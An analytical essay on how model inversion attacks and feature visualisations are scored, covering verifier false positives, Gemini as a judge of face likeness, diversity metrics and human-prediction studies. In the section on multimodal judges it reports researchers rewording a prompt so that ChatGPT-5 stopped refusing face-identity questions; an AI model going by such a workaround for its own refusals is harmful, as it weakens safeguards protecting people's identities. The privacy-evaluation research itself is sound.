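In one set-up, an attack called PPA reconstructed faces from a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. The verifier, an Inception-v3 also trained on FaceScrub, recognised 91.39% of them, while Gemini accepted 28.37%.

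### What a pass is worth

The two percentages don't reveal whether the verifier at least prefers the faces with a real likeness. For that, one has to split the images by Gemini's answer. The verifier passed 94.58% of the faces that Gemini accepted and 90.09% of those that it rejected. These are the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates, with Gemini's answers taken as correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a face which passes has a real likeness is

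$$\frac{0.9458\times0.2837}{0.9458\times0.2837+0.9009\times0.7163}\approx0.294$$

Passing the test raises the chance from 28.4% to about 29.4%. A failure is more informative because it lowers the chance to about 18%, but fewer than one face in eleven fails.

The last column of this table shows the result of the same calculation for other set-ups. All figures are percentages. The CIFAR-100 row is from an extra experiment, outside the 27 set-ups, on small photographs of animals, plants and objects in 100 classes.

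| Classes and attack | Verifier score | Gemini accepts | Verifier passes, when Gemini accepts | Verifier passes, when Gemini rejects | Likeness, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, PPA | 91.39 | 28.37 | 94.58 | 90.09 | 29.4 |
| FaceScrub, IF-GMI, generator trained on artworks | 72.50 | 1.56 | 90.91 | 72.21 | 2.0 |
| CelebA, PLG-MI | 98.73 | 73.73 | 98.46 | 99.49 | 73.5 |
| Dog breeds, PPA | 81.98 | 74.58 | 89.11 | 61.07 | 81.1 |
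| CIFAR-100, PPA | 66.00 | 45.00 | 76.11 | 57.73 | 51.9 |

With PLG-MI, the verifier passed the rejected faces slightly more often than the accepted ones, so a pass was no evidence that a face would be accepted. With the generator trained on artworks, the verifier gave the right name to nearly three quarters of the faces, but Gemini judged only about one in sixty to be a likeness. The painted style may have made Gemini stricter, but it evidently had little effect on the verifier. Across the 23 set-ups without a defence, the false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99%.

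In the first row of the table, a pass multiplies the odds that an image is a likeness by 1.05, compared with 4.5 in the earlier example, where the verifier accepts a fifth of unfaithful images.

The verifier does somewhat better on dogs and on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 percentages are consistent with a sample of 400 images, of which Gemini accepted 180. At that sample size, the 18-point difference between the two pass rates is about four standard errors, so the verifier's result is informative. However, an image that passes still has only about a 50% chance of being a likeness.

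### Methods and defences in a different order

Ho and colleagues' figures show that the verifier is more lenient to some methods than to others, which distorts comparisons between them. Two of the attacks, PLG-MI and LOMMA, used the same VGG-16 trained on CelebA. With one image generator, PLG-MI scored 98.73% under the verifier and LOMMA 90.13%, but under Gemini LOMMA led by 79.93% to 73.73%. With another generator, PLG-MI's lead under the verifier grew to 26 points, while LOMMA still led under Gemini, by 7. The order under Gemini stayed the same when Ho and colleagues ran its judgements three times.

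The inverted networks also rank differently by Gemini's acceptance rate than by verifier score. MobileNet-V2 ranks fourth of six by verifier score (83.37%), but Gemini accepted 47.18% of its faces and no more than about 30% of those from any other network. Ho and colleagues point to MaxViT, a transformer, which has a lower verifier score than ResNet-18 under the same attack (79.48% against 91.39%). This is a much weaker example, because MaxViT's acceptance rate from Gemini is only 1.8 points higher than ResNet-18's.

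For defences, they compared five versions of a ResNet-101:

| Defence | Verifier score | Gemini accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.69% | 28.68% |
| RoLSS | 43.47% | 19.46% |
| TTS | 42.52% | 18.44% |
| Transfer learning | 34.17% | 25.09% |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.56% | 10.54% |

RoLSS and TTS remove some of the connections that carry activations past a layer. Transfer learning freezes the early layers after training on public images and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. It ranks second of the four defences by verifier score and last by Gemini's evaluation. Ho and colleagues attribute this difference to the frozen layers. The verifier's early layers were trained on the private photographs, so the two networks have fewer features in common, and patterns that exploit one are less likely to work on the other. If so, most of the 50-point drop in the verifier score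 occurred because the two networks agreed less, and the faces hardly became less recognisable. Another measure of likeness, discussed below, conflicts with Gemini's evaluation of this defence.

### How good a judge Gemini is

These results depend on Gemini's answers, so its errors matter. On real FaceScrub photographs, it recognised 93.84% of matching people and wrongly accepted 4.41% of mismatched ones. Reconstructions are harder to judge. Ho and colleagues took 30 from each of ten set-ups, had four people judge each image, and kept the 215 images on which at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people had accepted and 22.88% of those they had rejected.

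The percentages are consistent with counts of 59 out of 62 images and 35 out of 153. The second count gives the false-positive rate of 22.88% a 95% interval from about 16% to 30%. The rate would probably be higher if it included the 85 images on which the raters disagreed.

In a separate comparison with human judgement, Ho and colleagues report false-positive rates of 15.13% for Gemini and 43.70% for the usual verifier. They do not state the sample size, but the smallest that fits both figures is 119 images that people rejected, of which Gemini accepted 18 and the verifier 52. At that size, chance could explain the difference between Gemini's two rates, but not its advantage over the verifier. The verifier's 43.70% is well below its average false-positive rate of about 69% in the 27 set-ups, where Gemini supplied the labels. This could be because the mix of attacks was different, or because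 doubtful images were removed, if the raters' answers went through the same filter. Either way, the very high rates in the main results should not be quoted as confirmed by people.

Gemini's errors mostly inflate its acceptance rate. Let $q$ be the share of faces it accepts, $s$ the share it accepts among those that people accept, and $e$ the share it accepts among those that people reject. The share that people would accept is then

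$$p=\frac{q-e}{s-e}$$

For the ResNet-18 faces, $q$ is 28.37%. If $s$ is 95.16%, $p$ is 16.5% when $e$ is 15.13% and 7.6% when $e$ is 22.88%. These values are rough because the error rates come from different set-ups.

Errors in the labels also shrink the measured difference between accepted and rejected faces, which makes the verifier look less discriminating than it is. We can correct for this if we assume that Gemini's mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's. With the lower error rate, the verifier's true-positive rate rises to about 98% and its false-positive rate stays near 90%. A pass then raises the chance of a likeness from 16.5% to 17.8%. So Gemini's errors do not explain why a pass is such weak evidence of a likeness in this set-up.

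Gemini's acceptance rate for the ResNet-18 faces was fairly stable. It varied by 0.4 points with the choice of reference photographs and by about 3 points with the wording of the question. Another version, Gemini 2.5, accepted 29.08% of the faces, but agreement between two versions of one product is limited evidence because they may well make the same mistakes.

### Multimodal models and faces

Other multimodal models could serve as the verifier, but not all of them work well. ChatGPT-5 refused about four in five questions. After Ho and colleagues removed the words about identity from the prompt, it refused fewer than 2% and was about as accurate as Gemini on real photographs.

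In *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) asked openly available models whether two photographs showed the same person. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would give 50%. The best model averaged 81.1% over six standard tests, compared with 97.3% for a specialised face-recognition network. On a further test, it was right 76.7% of the time on faces labelled Caucasian and 60.4% on faces labelled African, whereas the specialised network exceeded 97% for every group. Dataset licences prevented the researchers from testing commercial models, so these figures don't directly measure Gemini's accuracy. But the results show that a multimodal judge can be much less reliable for some people than for others, which an average over 530 people would hide.

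Several reference photographs seem to help. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares two collections and finds that every model did worse on the one with fewer images per person (3.6 on average, against 20.3). Two models that did well on the larger sets had error rates near 35% on the smaller ones. Ho and colleagues gave Gemini four photographs, so more might have improved its judgement. The acceptance rate varied by about 2 points when they tried between two and five, but that range is too narrow to show whether many more would help.

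### Adversarial patterns or a likeness that people miss

Why would a second network put the right name on a face that looks like somebody else? Ho and colleagues attribute many of these cases to what they call Type I adversarial features. A Type I example reverses the usual adversarial example: it looks different from the original, yet the network gives the same answer. If $f$ is the network, $o$ an ideal judge, $x$ a photograph of the target and $\hat{x}$ the synthetic image, then

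$$f(\hat{x})=f(x)\quad\text{and}\quad o(\hat{x})\neq o(x)$$

The fooling images of 2014 fit this definition, and so does any reconstruction that the inverted network accepts and an ideal judge rejects. This match is weaker evidence than Ho and colleagues suggest. A photograph of the target's lookalike would also fit the definition if it fooled the network, even though it contains no adversarial pattern.

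Their experimental evidence is a control with natural photographs. The verifier classified 89.04% of the ResNet-18 faces that Gemini had rejected as the target (the main results list 90.09% for the same set-up). They then took an equal number of photographs of strangers and assigned each one a FaceScrub identity at random. The verifier classified 0.94% of these as the assigned identity. With MaxViT as the verifier, the rates were 73.95% for the rejected faces and 0.22% for the photographs.

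The contrast is large, but the control was almost certain to give a low match rate. With 530 possible names assigned at random, a verifier should match about 0.19% of the photographs, regardless of how it classifies them. The observed 0.94% is about five times higher, for no stated reason. An optimiser selected the reconstructions to resemble the target according to one network, whereas the strangers were not selected for resemblance at all. The control therefore shows that the high pass rate is not due to chance, but not whether a meaningless pattern or a partial likeness causes it.

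A fairer control would search a large collection of photographs for the strangers that the inverted network misidentifies as the target with the highest confidence, then run those photographs through the verifier. Like the reconstructions, they would be selected for high scores on the inverted network, but no optimiser would have altered them. If nearly all of them passed, resemblance alone could account for much of the transfer. If few passed, the reconstructions must contain something that lookalikes do not.

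The second explanation is worth taking seriously because people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers* reports that students averaged 73.6% on a difficult matching test, while police officers it describes as having an exceptional memory for faces averaged 90.3%. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores on another test of 82% for students, 90% for forensic examiners and 97% for super-recognisers. An ordinary rater can therefore reject a real likeness that a specialised network can detect.

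Gemini accepted 4.41% of mismatched real photographs, but 15% to 23% of the reconstructions that people had rejected. Gemini was not trained to name the people in FaceScrub, so the extra acceptances also suggest that the rejected faces resemble the target more than a random stranger does, although adversarial patterns might affect Gemini too.

Measurements with a third network strengthen the case. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, ran the same attack on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub. They measured the distance from each reconstructed face to the nearest photograph of the target in the activations of FaceNet, a pretrained face-matching network. The average distance was 0.781. It was 1.251 for a network trained on randomly shuffled names. That network cannot have learned what anyone looks like, so 1.251 is roughly the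 distance between unrelated faces.

Suppose that the 71.63% of faces which Gemini rejected were no closer to the target than unrelated faces are. Even if all the others matched a photograph perfectly, the average distance could not be below

$$0.7163\times1.251\approx0.896$$

The measured average is lower. The two studies used different images, so the argument is not conclusive, but it implies that many faces Gemini would reject are still similar to the target by FaceNet's measure. Either these faces have a likeness that Gemini misses, or FaceNet responds to some of the same meaningless patterns as the verifier. Both probably occur, but no published experiment has measured the proportions.

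### An adversarially trained verifier

One way to make a verifier less sensitive to meaningless patterns is adversarial training, which penalises reliance on non-robust features. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tried this. They scored the same saved faces with a standard Inception-v3 and with an adversarially trained one. On real FaceScrub photographs, the two are nearly equally accurate, at 96.9% and 93.3%. On reconstructions they disagree badly. This table shows some of the results for ResNet-152 networks trained on FaceScrub:

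| Training of the inverted network | Standard verifier | Robust verifier | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarial, weaker | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarial, stronger | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| RoLSS defence | 47.4% | 47.0% | 0.858 |
| Transfer-learning defence | 15.1% | 13.1% | 1.088 |
| Anti-adversarial | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.225 |

The ordinary network yields almost twice as many recognisable faces as the strongly adversarially trained one according to the standard verifier, but about half as many according to the robust verifier. Smith and colleagues treat neither count as the truth. They conclude that the standard verifier underestimates the likeness of faces made from robust networks, which fits Feather and colleagues' finding that people recognise metamers from such networks more easily.

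The opposite bias is just as possible. Adversarially trained networks tend to rely on similar parts of an image, so the robust verifier may favour faces from networks trained like itself, much as X3D-S may favour clips from its relatives. Smith and colleagues did not collect human judgements that could decide between the two. The FaceNet distances, where lower means closer, don't fully support either. By this measure, the weakly adversarially trained network is slightly ahead of the ordinary one and the strongly trained one is slightly behind it, but the differences are much smaller than with either verifier.

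A cautious researcher could count only the faces that both verifiers recognise. The verifiers' separate scores imply that the share of such faces is between 28.6% and 46.3% for the ordinary network and between 33.1% and 43.0% for the strongly adversarially trained one. Because these ranges overlap, the scores don't determine which network would rank higher on this measure, even though the ranking looks clear with either verifier alone.

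FaceNet and both verifiers place the faces from the transfer-learning defence much further from the real photographs than those from RoLSS, but Gemini ranked transfer learning as the less effective of the two defences. These results do not strictly conflict, because Ho and colleagues used a ResNet-101 and possibly different settings for the defence. Still, the claim that the usual verifier ranks this defence wrongly needs more evidence than one multimodal judge.

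The last row of the table comes from an experiment by Torp and colleagues, who reversed adversarial training to make networks rely on non-robust features. They trained ten ResNet-152 networks, half of them this way, and the verifier score fell from 84% to 6.5%. The image generator probably explains the drop. It can draw faces but not arbitrary fine noise, so the optimiser can produce few of the features that a noise-reliant network responds to. That would reconcile the result with Ho and colleagues' explanation. If non-robust features carry over from one network to another, networks that rely on them should otherwise produce more false positives.

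Torp and colleagues also found that a network's accuracy under adversarial attack predicted its verifier score almost perfectly across 18 networks ($R^2$ about 0.95). When Smith and colleagues applied the published formula to 32 others, $R^2$ fell to 0.32. It reached 0.74 on those networks after they used the robust verifier, changed the settings of the attack and refitted the formula. The settings matter when interpreting any low score. For one defence, changing them raised the standard verifier's score from 10.5% to 69.2%, so the original score was low mostly because the optimiser had got stuck.

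### Verifiers trained on other data or for another task

Ho and colleagues attribute the problem to training both networks on the same photographs of the same people. An obvious remedy is to train the verifier on different data, as *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* does for ordinary objects. In one experiment, the inverted network and the verifier learned five types of military vehicle from separate sets of photographs. The verifier recognised 100% of the reconstructions in one run and 97% in another, while CLIP recognised 26% and 33%.

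CLIP's low scores on the reconstructed vehicles are weak evidence that using separate photographs did not help, because CLIP correctly classified only 11% of real test photographs of the vehicles before extra training and 36% after it. On the ten everyday classes of STL-10, CLIP instead recognised more images than the verifier did. The verifier's near-perfect scores on the reconstructed vehicles are still suspicious, because its accuracy on real ones was about 70%. Separate photographs from the same collection probably contain the same shortcuts, so using them removes agreement based on memorised details but not agreement based on biases in the data.

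Another approach drops the list of names. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which studies faces reconstructed from the numerical codes that recognisers store, uses separate face-matching networks to compare each reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with the real photograph $x$. If $h$ is the list of numbers that such a network computes for an image, the reconstruction passes when

$$\frac{h(\hat{x})^\top h(x)}{\|h(\hat{x})\|\,\|h(x)\|}\ge\tau$$

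The threshold $\tau$ is the value at which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common on real photographs. The study averages the results of two matching networks, each with a threshold of about 0.11. This test measures the right thing, whether the face matches the person's actual appearance, and the matching networks need not have learned that person's name. The threshold is its weak point because an error rate measured on photographs may not hold for synthetic faces, as the verifier with 96.9% accuracy on photographs shows.

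The inverted network can also be a different type of model from the verifier. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) reconstructed faces from models that give text answers to questions about pictures. They trained one such model, LLaVA, to name the people in FaceScrub. LLaVA correctly named more than 95% of the faces reconstructed from it. The usual Inception-v3 verifier recognised 37.6%, the multimodal judge accepted 61.0% and people accepted 56.9%. The verifier accepted the smallest share here, although it had accepted by far the largest in the earlier study.

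That reversal supports the view that false positives come largely from what two similar classifiers have in common. It also means that a verifier score can be too low or too high, depending on the pair of networks. The human figures may be unreliable, though. Across four models, people accepted between 53% and 57% of the FaceScrub faces, while the multimodal judge's rate ranged from 32% to 61%. Either the four models reveal faces about equally well and the multimodal judge is erratic, or the raters were not looking very closely, since careless answers to a yes-or-no question would also give rates near one half.

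### From faces to ordinary classes

Visualisations of ImageNet classes differ from these faces in ways that could make false positives either more or less common.

The most important difference is the image generator. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, worked out what it does to the gradient. The optimiser adjusts the generator's input $z$, not the pixels, so a small step changes the image by approximately

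$$-\eta\,JJ^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$$

where $\nabla_x\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the pixels, $\eta$ is the step size, and $J$ describes how the image changes with $z$. Multiplying by $JJ^\top$ removes every part of the gradient that points towards images the generator cannot draw.

For ordinary classifiers, nearly all of the gradient lies outside the directions the generator allows. Peng and colleagues measure the cosine between the gradient and its projection onto those directions, and find values only slightly above those of random vectors. Smith and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.144 for their ordinary FaceScrub network, so roughly 2% of the gradient's squared length remains after the projection. For the weakly adversarially trained network, the average is 0.420, or about 18%.

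DeepInversion, MACO and VITAL do not use a face generator to constrain their images. Their regularisers block some unnatural patterns, but the optimiser can still change individual pixels or phases in ways that a face generator would prevent. This leaves more room for non-robust features, so one might expect more false positives than with faces. CLIP recognises only a low share of DeepInversion's images, which is at least consistent with this.

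The generator also limits what a false positive can look like. A false positive on faces is typically a convincing picture of the wrong person. Without a generator, it may be a texture that nobody would take for an object, which is a more serious failure but easy to spot.

Object classes are also easier to judge than faces. Most people who cannot match two photographs of a stranger can still tell a volcano from a teapot, so the verifier is less likely to detect a likeness that people miss. A class visualisation is meant to show people the target, so it fails if they cannot see it, even if the image contains real information about the target. In a reconstructed face, that information would still matter for privacy, because an attacker could use a face-matching network to exploit it.

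The closest evidence on ordinary classes is the CIFAR-100 experiment, in which the verifier passed 57.73% of the images that Gemini rejected. The images are tiny, the attack used a generator trained on the related CIFAR-10, and nobody compared Gemini's answers on them with human judgements. The rate for dog breeds was similar, at 61.07%, and on real dog photographs Gemini wrongly accepted only 1.25% of mismatched pairs. Both results suggest that the problem extends beyond faces, though in a milder form than in the worst face set-ups. Neither rate can be subtracted from DeepInversion's 94.4% on ResNet-18 or from MACO's scores to correct for false positives.

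Such a number would be easy to get. It would require a set of class visualisations, a few real photographs of each class, a judge that was not trained on ImageNet labels, and people to check a sample of the judge's answers. Nobody seems to have done this for the methods compared earlier. At the price Ho and colleagues paid, judging one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would cost about 30 cents.

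## Variety and usefulness to people, which recognition scores do not measure

Even a verifier with no false positives would score each image separately, so a method's score would not fall if the method kept producing the same picture, or if people learned nothing about the network from its pictures.

### One image repeated

Suppose a method makes one image of a volcano that the verifier recognises, and a researcher submits $N$ copies of it. Every term in the verifier score is then 1:

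$$S_g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}1=100\%$$

A hundred different volcano images could not score higher than a hundred copies of one image that the verifier recognises. The usual standard error is also wrong for the copies, because it treats them as $N$ independent images.

Generating similar images repeatedly can hide part of what a network has learned. Hands appeared in Adaptive DeepInversion's images of a "hand-held computer" after Yin and colleagues added the term that rewards disagreement with a second network. A researcher who had only the earlier images could miss that the ResNet-50 associates hands with this class, and a verifier score would not reveal the omission. Comparisons that use a single image per class, such as the one by Fel and colleagues, cannot measure variety within a class.

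Privacy researchers have the same problem. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a private collection of five photographs. An attack that recovers one photograph and an attack that recovers all five both have an accuracy of 100%, but they differ in coverage, the share of the private photographs recovered.

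### How far Inception Score and FID detect repetition

The Inception Score detects complete repetition because it compares each image's class probabilities with the average over the whole set. If the set consists of copies of one image, each image's probabilities equal the average, so the divergence between them is zero and the score is $\exp(0)=1$, the lowest possible value.

The Inception Score does not detect repetition within classes. If a set contained 50 copies of a single image from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Inception classified them all correctly with full confidence, the average probability of every class would be 1/1,000. The divergence would then be $\ln 1000$ for every image, and the set would get the maximum score of 1,000, far above BigGAN's 178.0.

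FID does better, because it compares covariances as well as means. For copies of a single image the covariance $C$ is zero, and the formula reduces to

$$d^2=\|m-m_w\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}(C_w)$$

The last term is the total variance of the real images' activations, so a complete lack of variety raises FID a lot. Repetition within classes raises it much less. For example, if the class averages of a single activation have a variance of 1, and photographs vary around their class average with a variance of another 1, real photographs have a total variance of 2. A set with one perfectly typical image per class, copied many times, has a variance of 1, which adds $(\sqrt2-1)^2\approx0.17$ to FID. A set made from only one image would add 2.

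FID can also penalise harmless copies. In another example by Li and colleagues, two attacks recover the same four photographs, but one also outputs duplicates and has an FID of 27.52, against 18.29 for the other. Duplicating every image equally would have left the mean and covariance unchanged, so FID depends on the relative frequency of each picture, not on how many different pictures there are.

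Their replacement starts from the private photographs. The program assigns each reconstruction to the photograph closest to it. If $M$ is the number of photographs, $d_i$ the smallest distance among the reconstructions assigned to photograph $i$, and $c$ a constant, the score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\ \text{matched}}\frac{1}{d_i+c}$$

Photographs without a match add nothing to the score. With $c=1$ and perfect recoveries, an attack that recovers one photograph out of five scores 0.2, and an attack that recovers all five scores 1. Extra copies of a recovered photograph change neither score, although they can affect another version that uses average distances. The score suits an attack better than a class visualisation, because a visualisation can show what a network has learned about volcanoes without matching any particular photograph.

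Inception Score and FID both use a trained network to measure variety. If two pictures of a volcano differ in a way that hardly affects Inception's activations, FID counts them as near copies. Faint noise that people cannot see may count as variety if it shifts the activations. Some other evidence of variety depends on the inverted network itself. Yin and colleagues plotted the ResNet-50's late activations for "hand-held computer" and found that the images covered a wider area after each of two rounds with the extra term. For each of three classes, Görgün and colleagues divided the training photographs into ten clusters and made a VITAL image from the 50 photographs nearest to each cluster. The images covered the different clusters, but this variety came from the choice of photographs.

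### Training a new network on the images

A more demanding test is to train a new network on nothing but the synthetic images and then measure its accuracy on real ones. In the version that Yin and colleagues used, the inverted network is the teacher and the new network is the student. The student does not learn the target classes. It learns to reproduce all the probabilities that the teacher gives to each image:

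$$\min_{W}\ \sum_{\hat{x}}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\hat{x})\,\|\,p_S(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $W$ stands for the student's weights, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the class probabilities of teacher and student. Part of the result for CIFAR-10 came up earlier as evidence for the batch-normalisation penalty. These are the students' accuracies on real test images for all three pairs of networks:

| Images made with | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
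|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| DeepDream | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| DeepInversion | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
| Adaptive DeepInversion | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| *Teacher's own accuracy* | *92.34%* | *92.34%* | *95.42%* |

The step from DeepInversion to its adaptive variant is the most relevant to variety, because the variant favours images that the teacher recognises and the current student does not. The student, used as a verifier, would give these images a low score, yet adding them to the training set raised its accuracy on real images by 2 to 7 points. Yin and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties based on student accuracy, so the figures may be slightly too high.

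For ImageNet, they made 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 77.26% and trained a new network of the same design:

| Training images | Number | Training | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 76.1% |
| MS COCO photographs | 127,000 | 90 epochs | 72.3% |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 90 epochs | 68.0% |
| BigGAN | 215,000 | 90 epochs | 64.0% |
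| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 250 epochs, mixup | 73.8% |

An epoch is one pass through the training images, and mixup trains the network on blends of two images. The 73.8% is only 3.5 points below the teacher, but there is no result for photographs with the same longer training. The closest comparison is 68.0% against 76.1%, though the photographs outnumbered the other images.

In the verifier test, ResNet-18 recognised DeepInversion's images more often than photographs, but the images did worse than photographs as training material. Both results would make sense if the images show the typical features of each class very clearly, which makes them easy to recognise, but leave out much of the variation that a student network has to learn to handle in real photographs.

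A high Inception Score does not guarantee that images are useful for training. BigGAN's images had about three times DeepInversion's score, and there were more of them, but the student learned less from them. DeepInversion had the advantage of fitting its images to the teacher's activation statistics. BigGAN did better in another task, where Yin and colleagues removed half the filters from a ResNet-50 and retrained what was left. Its images restored the network's accuracy to 63.0%, compared with 55.9% for DeepInversion's. Adding about 25,000 images from the adaptive variant to DeepInversion's 165,000 raised DeepInversion's result to 60.7%.

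### What a student's accuracy leaves open

A student network can perform well even if its training images don't show their target classes, because it learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to them. If the images meant to show volcanoes showed teapots instead, the teacher would label them as teapots and the student would learn about teapots. For the same reason, photographs from COCO, a separate collection with its own labels, could train the student, and they did so better than DeepInversion's images.

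Images can also be useful for training a network without making sense to people. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues compared their method, DeepInversion, with DAFL, which trains a generator against a fixed teacher. They describe DAFL's images as unrecognisable and similar to fooling images. The student trained on them reached 92.22% accuracy, slightly more than the 91.43% for ordinary DeepInversion with the same pair of networks. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network likewise learned to classify real photographs from images that looked mislabelled to people.

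How much the choice of images matters also depends on what the student has already learned. Yin and colleagues added new classes of birds or flowers to a trained ResNet-18 and used synthetic images to stop it from forgetting the old classes. After training on the flowers, it correctly classified 68.0% of ImageNet photographs with DeepInversion's images and 65.7% with DeepDream's. After training on the birds, the figures were 65.5% and 56.0%. Both differences are small next to the gap of 65 points or more between the two methods in the verifier test, probably because this student starts as a copy of the teacher and only has to retain what it has learned.

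The test also takes a lot of computation. Making 215,000 images took 2,800 hours of processor time with the standard procedure, or about 260 with a faster one. The test gives one score for the whole set and cannot identify a bad image. It would hardly be worth running with one to three images per class, as in most of the comparisons above.

### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Feature visualisation is meant to help people understand a network, so the most direct test is whether people who have seen the images can predict what the network does. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this for hidden units of Inception V1, which have no correct label for a verifier to give.

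Each participant saw reference images for one unit, and then picked which of two new photographs excites the unit strongly. The other photograph excites it very weakly, and guessing would give 50%. The references were either synthetic images, made with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues, or photographs with extreme activations. In the main experiment, ten people were right 82% (±4) of the time with synthetic images and 92% (±2) with photographs. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without references, they were close to chance.

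Another experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy dropped to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Accuracy was not significantly higher for units that looked easy to interpret than for randomly chosen units.

The synthetic images helped, but a much simpler method helped more. The comparison favours photographs somewhat, since participants had to judge photographs from the same collection. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people need to understand what networks do with natural inputs. Still, a right answer does not show how much a participant has understood. Somebody who sees nine dog faces can pick out a tenth without knowing whether the unit responds to the whole face or just the eyes.

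### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images should have an advantage with such questions, because optimisation favours only what raises the unit's response, while a photograph of a dog's eye nearly always includes the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. The square was where it reduced the response most in one copy, and where the response stayed highest in the other. Participants saw nine reference images and then picked the copy they thought would excite the unit more.

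Five groups of 50 crowd workers saw different kinds of references. Two of the researchers also answered the questions, to estimate how well an expert could do:

| References | Crowd workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Among the crowd workers, only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Workers who saw synthetic images scored about seven points higher than those who saw no references. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible would score 63% without any references. Workers who saw synthetic images agreed less about individual questions than those who saw photographs, with a $\kappa$ of 0.14 compared with 0.33.

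The task uses a square of fixed size, which may cover too much or too little of what the unit responds to. This imprecision could hide a small advantage of synthetic images. But any advantage large enough to justify the usual claims about them should have been visible with 50 people per group.

### MACO and the older method

Fel and colleagues adapted this task to class outputs, to which the verifier test also applies. In a pilot with 42 people, they placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment. Participants who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one of the squares often covered only background. For the main study, the researchers put that square on another object or on a different part of the same object.

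The study recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174. One group saw images made with the Fourier method, one saw MACO's images with the mask that hides unimportant areas, one saw MACO's images without the mask, and a control group saw no visualisations. Everyone answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a ViT).

Compared with the control group, MACO raised the log-odds of a right answer by 0.69 with the mask and 0.92 without it. This multiplies the odds (the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one) by about 2.0 and 2.5. A person who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right 75% of the time with the mask and 79% without it. Both MACO groups also did significantly better than the Fourier group.

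The Fourier group did not differ significantly from the control group, but the older images may still have helped. MACO with the mask was 0.69 above the control group and 0.43 above the Fourier group, so the Fourier group was about 0.26 above the control group. If the standard error of this difference is 0.13, as in the other comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a moderate one.

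Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks while the older method does not. Their statistical model estimates a single effect of each method across all three networks, so it provides no separate evidence about the deeper ones. People found the ViT the hardest to predict overall. The analysis excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some may have misread the instructions, but misleading visualisations could also cause such low scores, and excluding these people's answers would hide that.

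### VITAL's user studies

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well class images fitted a given class name, rate how well images of hidden units fitted photographs that excite those units, and describe class images in their own words. Images made with VITAL did best in all three tasks.

The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, because participants did not know the class. A language model measured how close each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above those of MACO and DeepInversion. Like the verifier test, but with people, this shows that they recognise the class, not that they can predict the network's behaviour. The design of the hidden-unit ratings favours VITAL, because VITAL matches its images to patches of photographs that excite the unit, and participants compared the images with such photographs.

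A separate study with 42 people used the covered-photograph task on a ResNet-50. For class outputs, participants were right every time with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% of the time with MACO and 90.5% of the time with the Fourier method. These percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method, in which case participants would have made four errors with the Fourier method and none with VITAL. If these two methods were equally good, all four errors would occur with the same method about one time in eight. For hidden units, the scores were 95.2% for VITAL, 88.9% for MACO and 87.3% for the Fourier method.

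Görgün and colleagues do not report a control group that saw no images, so such high scores are hard to interpret. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people reached 83% with no visualisations.

### Do verifier scores predict how well people do?

Neither Fel and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues calculate a correlation between verifier scores and people's accuracy in these tasks. Feather and colleagues found that other networks' recognition of metamers correlated with people's, but their task was to name what an image shows rather than to predict a network's response.

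The published averages allow a rough comparison for the ResNet-50. CLIP's scores rank VITAL first, followed by DeepInversion, MACO and the Fourier method. People's accuracy for class outputs follows the same order, except that VITAL and DeepInversion tie, so the rank correlation is 0.95. The ResNet-50's own scores put DeepInversion slightly ahead of VITAL, but their correlation with people's accuracy is the same. With only four methods and so few errors, the data cannot show that the verifier adds anything to the score it is meant to check.

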